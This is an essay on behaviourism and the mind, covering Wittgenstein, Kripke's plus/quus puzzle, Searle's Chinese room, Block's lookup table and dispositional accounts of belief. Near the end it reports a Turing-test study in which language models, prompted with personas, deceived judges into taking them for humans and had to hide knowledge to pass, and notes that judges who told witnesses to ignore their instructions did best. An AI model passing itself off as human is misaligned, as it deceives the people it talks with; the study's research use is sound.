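A practised reader and a beginner who has guessed a word may have the same thing in mind as they say it, so we want to say that different mechanisms must be at work in their brains. Wittgenstein called such mechanisms "only hypotheses", models that we make to explain what we observe. He imagined a trainer who uses people as reading-machines. Early on, a pupil happens to say a word correctly, and the trainer calls it an accident. Later the pupil gets one word after another right, and the trainer says that he can read. Wittgenstein thought it makes no sense to ask which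 word the pupil read first unless we lay down an answer, such as the first word in the first run of fifty correct ones. If a device like a pianola turned marks into sounds, we could say that it began to read when somebody connected certain wires, but the change when the pupil began to read was a change in his behaviour.

Feelings don't settle whether someone understands, either. A man pretending to read Russian might recite a memorised sentence while looking at the page, and he would probably feel that he was cheating. But if a drug made a fluent reader feel that he was reciting from memory while he read aloud a page he had never seen, we would hardly conclude that he wasn't reading.

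### Was Wittgenstein a behaviourist?

These passages sound like Ryle, and it is easy to see why people have called Wittgenstein a behaviourist. *Wittgenstein on Reading* (1985) describes the aim of his remarks on reading as purely negative. He wanted to undermine every attempt to explain what reading is by mental states, experiences or the workings of the brain. If all such explanations fail, it may seem that only behaviour is left.

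In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein has an imaginary critic ask whether he is "a behaviourist in disguise". He answers that if he speaks of a fiction, it is a "grammatical fiction". He seems to mean that we have a false picture of how words such as "remember" work, not that nobody remembers anything. When the critic asks him to admit that pain behaviour with pain differs from pain behaviour without it, he replies, "What greater difference could there be?" He blames the dispute over behaviourism on a step that both sides take without noticing, which is to talk about mental processes whose nature they hope to discover later. One side then insists that these unknown processes exist, and the other denies it.

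Whether this shows that Wittgenstein was not a behaviourist depends on what we count as behaviourism. He agreed with behaviourists that understanding is not a hidden process behind what people say and do, but he did not define it in terms of behaviour. He thought that "reading" covers a family of cases, and that we use different criteria for it in different circumstances. Those circumstances can include a person's past. A follower of Wittgenstein could therefore deny that Block's lookup-table machine understands addition because it never learned any arithmetic, without mentioning how it finds its answers. A behaviourist who defines understanding by what a thing can do now cannot give that reason. Such a behaviourist can still accept Wittgenstein's idea that understanding is an ability, but has to say which ability it is.

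### People who understand but don't show it

Suppose the behaviourist says that to understand Chinese is to be disposed to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says in Chinese. The usual counterexamples work against this account as they did against the behaviourist account of intelligence. A prisoner who understands his guards' language may hide this for years so that they will talk freely in front of him. The brain-injured patients who followed commands covertly had understood them. Chisholm and Geach's point holds too, since a woman who understands a French request for the salt will pass it only if she wants to oblige and can tell which pot it is in.

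Changing "disposition" to "capacity" handles these cases about as well as it did before, and it leaves the same difficulty about which internal conditions the definition may mention. Wittgenstein gave a reason to doubt that anyone could list all these conditions. He pointed out that "I can walk" may mean that I have the time or that I am strong enough again, and he warned against supposing that some complete set of conditions would guarantee that a person walks.

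Many children of emigrants follow everything their grandparents say but can't form a sentence in the language, so they answer in English. On a behaviourist account, understanding a language must therefore be a capacity to respond sensibly in some way, not necessarily in that language.

### Can someone fake Chinese?

If Block is right, nobody without intelligence could feign it perfectly. Understanding Chinese is different, because there is nothing impossible about this mixture of mental states:

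[intelligence + no understanding of Chinese + an overwhelming desire to seem to understand it + a vast memory]

The pretender thinks in English and uses his intelligence to recall which Chinese characters come next. Block's man who memorised Chinese replies would fit this description.

A perfect actor can converse in typed Chinese without understanding a word of it, so the capacity to converse is not sufficient for understanding the language. This counterexample does not require a mindless machine.

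However, the man can pass only as someone who speaks no language but Chinese. If someone asks him in English what he has just been discussing in Chinese, he can't say, whereas a bilingual speaker could. If he had also memorised English answers to questions about what each character means, he would start to learn Chinese by giving them. He would also learn it by acting on what people say. Suppose he has learned what to do in response to every remark in every situation, such as blowing on his soup when he hears one string of sounds and shutting the window when he hears another. A man with ordinary wits who can see what he is doing would soon notice which sounds go with which things.

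Shieber thought it silly to say that someone who had spoken perfect Italian for an hour was only faking his fluency. His view seems too strong for an hour's conversation, but it may well be right about someone who has lived his whole life in Italy. A behaviourist should therefore define understanding a language by everything a speaker can do with it, not just by conversation.

### Plus and quus

Even that much behaviour may not settle what a person understands. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to keep adding two and does so correctly up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and when his teacher protests, he says he went on in the same way. Saul Kripke based an argument on such cases in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

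Suppose that Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that when she said "plus" in the past, she meant a different function, "quus". Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes it with the sign ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

All Jones's past answers fit both functions. If she meant quus and wants to use the word as she did before, she ought to answer 5. Kripke called the suggestion that she meant quus "absolutely wild", but asked what fact about her makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows her a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought. The problem is whether there was any fact about what she meant, not whether she can discover it.

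A behaviourist will naturally say that Jones was disposed to answer 125 all along, though nobody had asked her. On this view, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers. Kripke made three objections.

Our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers like these, and Jones's dispositions will then fit both functions.

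We are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and says that 19 and 19 make 28. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means some other function, and 28 is the right answer for that function.

Finally, meaning seems to concern what someone should say, which can differ from what she is disposed to say. If Jones means addition by "+", she should answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, even if she is tired and will answer 115.

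### Can dispositions do better?

Simon Blackburn answered the point about finite dispositions by comparing Jones to a glass. A glass is disposed to break in endlessly many places, including the star system Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps Jones is likewise disposed to give the sum of numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian replied that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing anything about the glass, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion. The example of the shop-window dummy raised the same difficulty.

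A dispositionalist might do better to look at how Jones adds. If she works in columns, she needs only 200 dispositions for the digits, one for each pair with or without a carried 1, and a disposition to move on to the next column. Together these determine the sum of numbers of any length. The sceptic will ask why she isn't instead disposed to stop at the billionth column and write 5. It seems fair to answer that nothing in Jones corresponds to such a change, just as nothing in the glass makes it stop being fragile at a certain distance from Earth. But this answer relies on what goes on in Jones when she adds. An onlooker can see the steps if she works on paper, but if she adds in her head, the dispositionalist is explaining her meaning by how she produces her answers, which a behaviourist hoped to leave out.

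Mistakes may be the harder problem. Jared Warren, who defended the dispositional view in 2020, accepts that solving the problem of finite dispositions depends on solving this one. A disposition to correct an answer can show that the answer was a mistake. Smith, for example, would presumably withdraw his if he counted out two piles of nineteen matches. But other people are disposed to "correct" right answers when they are tired or bullied. The dispositionalist therefore has to say which corrections count, without saying that they are the ones that bring Smith closer to what he means.

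Many philosophers doubt that meaning tells anyone what she should do. *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* argues that neither Kripke nor his followers fully spelled out the normativity objection, and tries to supply a valid version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only a conditional "should" in mind. If Jones wants to keep using "plus" as she has used it, she should say 125. A dispositionalist can accept this if he can say which answer agrees with her past use, so the objection adds little to the other two.

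### What Kripke's argument leaves alone

Kripke's argument differs from the other objections because nobody in it behaves as if she understood when she doesn't. Someone who meant quus by "plus" would understand quus. At most, the argument shows that behaviour doesn't determine what Jones understands by "plus", but it might still determine that she understands something. An hour's sensible conversation is compatible with her meaning either addition or quus if the two functions differ only for numbers that nobody could type in an hour.

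The sceptic goes on to conclude that nobody means anything by any word, which would leave nothing to understand. But that conclusion would be as bad for everyone else as for behaviourists. *Rule-Following and the Irreducibility of Intentional States* points out that the dispositions Kripke criticised are the kind of causal roles that functional explanations of the mind rely on. Kripke also denied that an image, a special experience or a machine that embodies addition could fix what Jones means. His argument therefore does not support psychologism, since looking inside Jones would not answer the sceptic either.

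Kripke thought the sceptic's conclusion "insane and intolerable", and proposed on Wittgenstein's behalf that we can talk about meaning without any such fact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the proposal lets us say that a woman means green by "green" if we see that she uses the word as we do. Her behaviour is still our ground for saying what she means, but her meaning doesn't consist in her own dispositions.

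### Searle in the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) described a case in which, he argued, the answers are right but there is no understanding. He had in mind programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program answers that he didn't, because it has stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

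Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which to him is "meaningless squiggles". Rules in English tell him which characters to pass out in response to others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the rules a program. He becomes so quick at this that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument runs roughly as follows:

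1. If running a certain program were sufficient for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program in the room.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. Therefore running the program is not sufficient for understanding Chinese.

Searle's conclusion is about programs rather than behaviour. His target is what he calls "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. A supporter of strong AI thinks that the program matters, whereas a behaviourist thinks that any mechanism will do if the responses are right. Searle says that no set of formal principles would be enough for understanding, which goes further than saying that machines can give the same answers while working on different principles.

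Still, he blames the popularity of strong AI partly on "a residual behaviorism or operationalism", and says the example shows that two systems could both pass Turing's test when only one understands. If the right answers and the right program together are not enough for understanding, the right answers alone can't be enough.

### Does the whole system understand?

The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the characters, does all the work in his head, and goes outdoors. The whole system is now inside him. The man still understands no Chinese, and so, Searle says, neither does the system, because it is just a part of him.

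This last step doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a long book contains a short chapter. But Searle also argues that if there are now two systems in his head, they are nothing alike. One knows that the English word "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the other knows only that one squiggle follows another. He thinks the only reason to credit the second with understanding is that it gives the right answers by running a program, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute. If it were enough, he adds, we might have to say that his stomach understands things, because we can describe digestion as information processing too.

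The comparison with the stomach is weak, because a stomach cannot discuss a story. Searle is still right that the systems reply gives no reason to think that the system understands, but his own example gives no strong reason to deny it. We should expect the man who follows the rules to see only squiggles whether or not the system understands Chinese. McDermott made a similar complaint about judging a computer by what a clerk inside it would know.

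*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* faults the systems reply for never saying what understanding is, and examines the rulebook instead. Someone outside the room could ask in Chinese for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite book can't list all the answers and must contain a method for working them out. A test of fixed length allows only finitely many questions, so a book could in principle list every answer, but any book of a practical size would still need such methods. The room therefore differs from Block's machine, which has no method for sums. This shows that the room understands only if understanding requires nothing more than producing correct answers by a general method, which Searle denies.

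### Why Block does not follow Searle

Block has an example much like Searle's. He imagines a robot built to behave as you do, with a tiny man inside it who speaks only Chinese and has a manual that describes your psychology. Somebody asks the robot in English who its favourite philosopher is. The man works out from the manual what noise you would make, and has the robot say "Heraclitus", without understanding the question or the answer. Block later thought he had gone too far in doubting this kind of robot.

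Even in 1981, Block rejected Searle's general conclusion. If a theory treats thought as symbol manipulation, one could replace the mechanism it describes with a little man who follows rules. So if the little man's ignorance were decisive, no such theory could be true. Block thinks that some systems run by little men are intelligent. When one isn't, he says, it is because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among ours.

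He also distrusts intuitions about such cases. William Lycan pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a person's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block thinks an example with a single little man avoids this illusion, but he still wants to know where an intuition comes from before he relies on it. He traces our verdict on the lookup-table machine to its extremely simple processing. The verdict on the Chinese room can't have the same source if the rulebook is as complicated as a mind. It seems to come from the man's ignorance of Chinese, but he is only one part of what produces the answers.

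Searle's conclusion is therefore much stronger than Block's. Block holds that at least one kind of processing is too poor for intelligence. Searle holds that no program, however rich, is sufficient for understanding, and that a machine would need causal powers equal to those of the brain. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might have these powers.

### Does the room add anything against behaviourism?

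As a counterexample, Searle's room has one advantage over Block's lookup table. Its rulebook can contain rules for computing answers instead of a list of them all, so it need not be impossibly large, and the replies that depend on the size of Block's machine don't exclude it. A man following the rules by hand would be extremely slow, but a computer could run the same program at a normal speed.

By contrast, it is much less certain that the room lacks understanding. While the rules are in a book, a behaviourist needn't say that the man understands Chinese, because he can't answer anything without the book. Only the man and the book together have the capacity to converse in Chinese, and the systems reply disputes the claim that they don't understand it. Once Searle has memorised the rules, he has the capacity himself. He is then a counterexample to the view that understanding Chinese is the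 capacity to converse in it, but a behaviourist has already had to give up that view because of the man who memorised replies. A wider account doesn't count Searle as understanding Chinese, because he can't say in English what the story was about and wouldn't look round if someone warned him in Chinese that the room was on fire.

Searle answers the demand for more behaviour by imagining himself inside a robot. Unknown to him, some of the characters he receives come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back move its arms and legs. He accepts that if a robot behaved just as we do, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with thoughts about the world, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But once we learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols he couldn't read, he says, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". However, the robot is what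 acts like a Chinese speaker, not Searle, so the systems reply can be made again.

To block that reply, Searle would have to memorise the robot's program too and use his own eyes and hands. He would then see a hamburger whenever people used the Chinese word for one, and he would learn the word. To prevent this, we have to suppose that everything his eyes take in reaches him only as meaningless symbols, and that his hands move without his knowing what they do. It is fairly clear that a man who passes characters through a slot need not understand Chinese, but far from clear whether a body that lives a whole life in Chinese understands it when a man inside that body sees only meaningless symbols.

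## For which mental states does the inner mechanism matter?

We can more easily doubt that Searle's robot feels anything than that it understands Chinese. If the robot stubs its toe and yells, we may grant that it knows the Chinese word for "toe" and still wonder whether it feels pain. So an example in which behaviour stays the same but the inner mechanism differs may refute behaviourism about one mental state but not another.

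### Zombies and inverted colours

Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" for what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as how a toothache feels or how red looks. In a January 2026 interview, Block told the physicist Sean Carroll that nobody can define it and that one can only point to examples. He distinguishes it from "access consciousness", the availability of information for reasoning, deciding and reporting.

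Your zombie twin is an exact physical copy of you that has no experiences. It winces in the dentist's chair and complains afterwards, but it feels no pain. If such a twin is possible, behaving like someone in pain is not sufficient for pain. But because the twin has your brain as well as your behaviour, its possibility would also count against physicalism, the view that experience is entirely physical. Many critics of behaviourism accept physicalism, and they don't need so strong an example. A physicalist such as Block can use a being that behaves as you do but works differently inside and feels nothing.

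Inverted colour experience is a less extreme example. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagined identical twins, one of whom has had colour-inverting lenses in his eyes since birth. An adult who put these lenses in would say that red things now looked green, but this twin has never seen colours any other way. He learns to call grass green and fire hydrants red, and by age 21 the twins are functionally equivalent, meaning that their inner states have the same causal relations to one another, to stimuli and to behaviour. Block thought this was at least some evidence that grass looks to one twin the way fire hydrants look to the other.

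There may be real cases of inverted colour experience. The eye's red and green cones normally contain different pigments. In one inherited form of colour blindness, the green cones contain the red cones' pigment, and in another, the red cones contain the green cones' pigment. Someone who inherited both defects would have the pigments swapped. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out that such a person might see red where others see green. Block told Carroll that people with this condition exist and would pass for normal even to themselves. But whether their experience is inverted depends on how the cones connect to the rest of the visual system, and nobody can yet test the relevant assumptions.

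A behaviourist can say that the twin's visual system adapted in infancy, so that grass looks the same to both twins. That is possible, but it assumes that the twin's behaviour doesn't settle how grass looks to him. The behaviourist can instead deny that there is any further fact about how it looks, as many followers of Wittgenstein did. Something close to behaviourism about experience survives. Block (2001), in *Behaviorism revisited*, calls behaviourism "a dead doctrine" but finds an unusual form of it in a theory that Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë had just published.

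Neither example bears directly on intelligence. The twins are equally good at algebra, and so are you and your zombie. Block also argued that inversion makes little sense for belief. Suppose one man believes that the beer is in the fridge and not in the cupboard, and another believes the reverse. If they differ in nothing else, they will look in different places when they want a beer. It is hard to see how two people could differ only in these beliefs and still act alike in every possible situation.

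### Could thought require experience?

Zombies would threaten a behaviourist account of intelligence if nothing could think without having experiences. Searle later defended a view close to this, that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious. A man who has never heard of chemistry may want water without wanting H₂O, though he would reach for the same glass in either case. Searle thought that neither the man's behaviour nor the state of his nerve cells could settle which he wanted, because that depends on how he would think of the water if his desire became conscious.

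Other philosophers believe in "cognitive phenomenology", an experience of thinking or understanding something that is distinct from any images or inner speech that go with it. Galen Strawson, who invented the Weather Watchers, compared a Frenchman and an Englishman who doesn't know French listening to the same news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds, but the Frenchman's experience is different because he understands them. Some defenders of cognitive phenomenology also hold that this kind of experience makes a thought the thought it is.

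Strawson's example gives good reason to think that understanding usually affects experience, but not that it consists in experience. The Frenchman differs in what he can do as well as in what he experiences, since he can tell you what the newsreader said. Searle's example has a similar weakness, because a man who wanted water but not H₂O might refuse a bottle labelled only "H₂O". Searle could reply that no amount of behaviour fixes exactly what someone means, as Kripke's sceptic argues about "plus". But the sceptic also denies that conscious experience fixes it.

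Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, takes the opposite view. He defines a person's cognitive properties as the mental properties she shares with her zombie twin. If zombies are possible, he says, some of them are clearly more intelligent than others, and some like tofu. This won't persuade anyone who thinks thought requires experience, because his definition presupposes that it doesn't.

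Block gave Carroll a better reason to separate thinking from feeling. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but a machine can carry out the computations that describe how water freezes without freezing anything. Block thinks nobody knows whether experience is like reasoning or like freezing. If he is right about reasoning, a machine could think without feeling anything.

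Even if a zombie couldn't think, that would not support Block's psychologism. The zombie processes information exactly as you do, so a difference in processing could not explain why you think and it doesn't.

### Beliefs in the fridge and in the head

Belief is harder to place. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, revived Ryle's idea that believing something is a matter of dispositions, but he included dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he is disposed to look there when he wants one, to feel surprised if he finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls this cluster a "dispositional stereotype". No single disposition in it is necessary or sufficient for the belief, and someone may fit the stereotype only in part. A mother may insist that her son doesn't smoke marijuana,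 but feel suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes and tell her therapist that she is worried. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, we needn't look for a deeper fact about what she really believes.

People who hide their beliefs are no great problem for this account. Joe may be too stingy to admit he has beer, but he will still think about it silently, and he will talk freely once the thirsty guest has gone. Schwitzgebel excuses deviations from the stereotype if they occur only in special circumstances like these. He doubts that any rule could list all the excuses, and leaves the matter to practised judgement. A behaviourist who wanted to translate belief into behaviour couldn't excuse Joe this way, because he would have to mention Joe's desire to keep his beer, but Schwitzgebel is not attempting a translation.

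On Schwitzgebel's account, belief depends on more than behaviour but doesn't require any particular mechanism. Block's lookup-table machine would have the right dispositions to speak. If it never felt surprise or drew a conclusion, it would lack the other dispositions that the account associates with belief, and we wouldn't need to mention how it finds its replies to deny that it believed anything. But a defender of the machine will say that it does draw conclusions, and the account doesn't settle whether it does.

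Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, think this approach shares behaviourism's main fault. In their view, behaviourism failed more because it could not accommodate successful explanations in psychology than because it left out consciousness. Those explanations describe how the mind computes with representations. They hold that to believe something is to store a representation of it in the right way. The same representation can serve as a belief or as a desire, depending on how the mind uses it, which would explain why anyone who can believe that it is raining can also want it to rain.

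Some philosophers explain conflicted people by supposing that the mind keeps its beliefs in separate fragments. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could believe all three as long as he didn't bring them together. Similarly, a man may sincerely say that all races are equal but cross the street to avoid a black stranger, because his speech draws on one fragment and his habits on another.

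We can also test whether someone has stored a belief. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets will agree that there are fewer than 127. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that, other things being equal, someone who has to infer this will take longer to agree than someone who has already stored it. If they are right, we could detect the difference in mechanism by timing the answers.

This kind of evidence can tell us a good deal about how human belief works, but it is still evidence from behaviour. It doesn't show that a being with all our dispositions, including our delays, would have no beliefs if it stored nothing like a sentence. Schwitzgebel wrote in *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) that he would abandon his account if scientists found the one structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school, which he thinks they are far from doing.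 *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* accuses his opponents of mistaking "a cartoon sketch of the mind" for its real architecture. His caution seems right for a definition of belief, but a psychologist explaining why Lewis didn't notice the contradiction needs more than a list of Lewis's dispositions.

The table sets the objections to behaviourism against five mental states.

| State | Does its effect on behaviour depend on other mental states? | Can someone have it without showing it? | Could a perfect actor feign it? | Could something with different insides behave the same and lack it? |
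|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Belief | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a single belief | Yes, if belief requires stored representations |
| Intelligence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the lookup table doesn't think |
| Understanding a language | Yes | Yes | In conversation, but probably not in a whole life | Disputed |
| Consciousness | Yes | Yes | Only if something without experience can have desires | Probably |

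An atheist with an overwhelming wish to pass for a believer could feign belief in God for a lifetime, but he could not feign all his beliefs at once, because he would need some real ones to keep up the pretence. Having beliefs at all is therefore like having intelligence, in that neither can be feigned.

### How much does the lookup table prove?

Psychologism implies that some mechanisms rule out intelligence, while chauvinism about mechanisms implies that intelligence requires one particular kind. An intermediate claim is that intelligence requires processing of at least a certain richness. If we agree that the lookup table doesn't think, it supports psychologism but not the other two claims. Block made a similar point about consciousness in the interview with Carroll. He said that we may not know which inner processes are responsible for consciousness, but we can rule out a lookup table.

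Block uses the claim about richness to explain why the table fails. He illustrates the minimum standard he has in mind by suggesting that tigers could perhaps turn out to be automata, but not ideas. He may be right about the table, but the table example doesn't establish that intelligence has such a minimum, since someone could reject the table for another reason, such as that it never learned anything.

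Pelczar denies there is any such minimum. His version of Block's robot with stored movements runs on a workbook of spreadsheets. Each sheet lists possible states of the sense organs in its first column, a movement for each in the second, and the number of the next sheet to open in the third. The machine needs many sheets so that its response to a stimulus can depend on everything that has happened to it. With only one, it would always respond to the same stimulus in the same way and could never learn. Pelczar thinks anything has your beliefs, desires and intelligence if its brain relates inputs to outputs as yours does, so he thinks this machine has them too.

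Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson object that earlier states of such a machine don't cause later ones in the right way, because someone has written everything down in advance. Pelczar replies with a story about a demon who wrote down every state your brain could ever be in. Your brain can't change by itself, so at each moment the demon puts it into the state listed for that moment in his notebook. Pelczar holds that you would still have your beliefs. That may be right, but your brain would still have many interacting parts at every moment, whereas the machine has only an open spreadsheet. The example therefore shows that a system can think even if its states were written down in advance, but not that it can think without interacting parts.

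Pelczar is more convincing about efficiency. Warm-blooded animals use more energy to keep a suitable body temperature than cold-blooded ones, but nobody concludes that they don't regulate their temperature. A wasteful brain might likewise think. If our brains count as intelligent even though more efficient ones are conceivable, it is hard to say why a less efficient one shouldn't. But requiring richness need not mean requiring efficiency, as Block's particle-tracking computer shows, since it does an enormous amount of work.

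His main positive argument is that we posit beliefs and desires to explain what people do. The features of the brain that directly produce behaviour are its input–output features, so he argues that beliefs and desires are those features. He treats pain differently because people don't have to posit their own pain. But things we posit to explain something often have a nature of their own, like the virus that causes polio.

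Block's Martians count against the claim that one particular kind of mechanism is required, but that claim is more plausible for experience than for intelligence. Pelczar describes Block as holding that only systems with the brain's kind of electrochemical signalling can have minds. Block was more cautious when he spoke to Carroll. He considered it about equally likely that consciousness depends on the computations a system performs and that it depends on the biological mechanisms that perform them. Even if it depends on the mechanisms, he allowed that a different material might do if it worked in a similar way. He confined the suggestion to consciousness, and thought that computation might well be enough for reasoning.

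### Bodies run by little men

In 1978 Block tested functionalism with a stranger example. He began with a drinks machine that has two states and sells Coke for ten cents. In the first state, a dime buys a Coke, and a nickel puts the machine into the second state. In the second, a nickel buys a Coke, a dime buys a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. On a simple version of functionalism, your mental states are states in a much larger table of such rules.

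Block imagined a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. Lights on the wall show which signals are coming from the sense organs, and a card on a board shows the current state. Each man has one job. For instance, when the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". Together, the men carry out the whole table that describes you. In another version, the people of China do the same for an hour with two-way radios. Block doubted that either system would have any mental states, and especially that it would have experiences. He answered the objection that a nation would react too slowly by saying that we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse film.

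The doubt weakens for thought if the men instead carry out the steps that a true scientific psychology would find in you. For example, one man fetches items from a list, and another compares them with something in storage. If remembering something is storing a sentence-like object that expresses it, and one of the men has stored such an object, we have reason to say that the system remembers. We have no similar reason to say that it feels pain, unless feeling pain is just another kind of information processing.

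Block also imagined people smaller than electrons, who fly spaceships in formation to imitate the particles of ordinary matter. If you moved to their part of the universe and ate food grown there, after a few years your body would consist mostly of their ships. Block saw no reason why you would stop thinking or feeling. Your neurons would work as before, whereas the hollow head has men in place of neurons.

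These verdicts are less stable than the one on the lookup table. The presence of little people seems decisive in the hollow head but irrelevant in the spaceships, even though an onlooker could not tell either being from an ordinary person. Block himself doubted that "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" seems any more likely to have experiences than a group of little men. We overlook how strange brains are because we know that we have both brains and experiences.

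### Computing a person

Block found three related devices harder to judge. The first is the computer that tracks your particles. The second uses a theory of how neurons work and a record of the state of each of yours to calculate how they will change. The third is the robot that deduces your replies from a description of your psychology. In 1981 Block called all three "arguably" unintelligent. He argued that the third manipulates descriptions of your thinking, and that it is far from obvious that this is itself thinking.

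All of these devices do elaborate work before they answer, so if they don't think, the reason is not the lack of richness that makes the lookup table defective. Shieber remarks in a note that Block's claim about the third device is hard to distinguish in spirit from Searle's view that no program is enough for understanding. Block later conceded that the claim went too far, but left open that its hedges might make it literally true.

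Block had good reason to retreat. He himself judges a system run by a little man by whether the causal relations among its states mirror those among ours. A computer that worked out your decisions from your beliefs and desires would probably need a state for each of them, and those states would have to affect one another much as your beliefs and desires do, so by Block's test it might well think. It is then hard to dismiss a device that calculates what your neurons do, because your psychology depends on what they do. A similar argument applies to a device that calculates what your particles do.

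Someone who accepts this argument can still deny that the lookup table thinks, because the table doesn't go through your reasoning at any of these levels. They can also doubt that any of the three devices feels pain, since calculating what neurons do may no more produce pain than calculating how water freezes produces cold.

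## What do real machines that behave alike but work differently show?

Large language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text. Philosophers argue about them much as they argue about Block's machine, but these models exist, whereas nobody has built a table that holds an hour of conversation or a computer that tracks every particle in a person's body. Some of the argument about language models relies on experiments, which nobody can run on the imaginary machines.

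### Passing for five minutes

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges exchange typed messages with two witnesses at once, a person and a program, and then say which was the person. In the first two studies, 126 students and 158 paid online volunteers took turns as judge and witness in about a thousand games of up to five minutes each. A third study had 205 volunteers and 396 games, each lasting fifteen minutes, and a typical conversation contained 22 messages.

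Some of the language models received brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human and background information such as recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The study included ELIZA to check that the judges could spot a weak program.

| Program | Given a persona? | Time limit | How often judges took it for the human |
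|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

The models with a persona passed, because judges did no better than they would have by guessing. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish. The researchers had expected the language and culture to reveal the machine, but in 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Speech seems to be harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged human speakers of English to be human 87 per cent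 of the time, but judged no artificial system to be human more than 38 per cent of the time.

These results support Block's complaints about judges. GPT-4.5 did twice as well with a persona as without one, though being asked to use slang is unlikely to have made it more intelligent. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Judges who chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something were right unusually often, so a model with broad general knowledge has to hide some of it to pass. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a witness seems rather than how intelligent it is.

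The behavioural account requires a capacity to answer sensibly whatever anyone says, and a few minutes of small talk is a poor sample of that. Shieber's calculation about testing for a general capacity assumed that the judge picks his questions at random from everything he might ask, but these judges mostly asked what strangers usually ask one another. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Turing also did not make five minutes the standard for thinking; the figure belongs to his prediction about machines around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out.

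We can test for the wider capacity by changing a familiar question and seeing whether the answer changes too. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a boy's father, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) report in *Deflating Deflationism* that language models kept giving this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. This looks like recall, but people make similar slips. Many will say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah who built it. Such mistakes show that a system sometimes answers from memory, as people do, but not that it has no other way of answering.

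### Are language models lookup tables?

In a 2024 introduction to language models for philosophers, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner treated Blockhead as a hypothesis to test. The hypothesis is that a model does well only because its training text already contained the questions and their answers.

This hypothesis concerns a table filled from existing text, which could be small enough to exist but would have no answer to a new question. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) compares it to a printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give the product of 13 and 12. Block's table would cover even questions that nobody has ever asked, but it is too large to exist.

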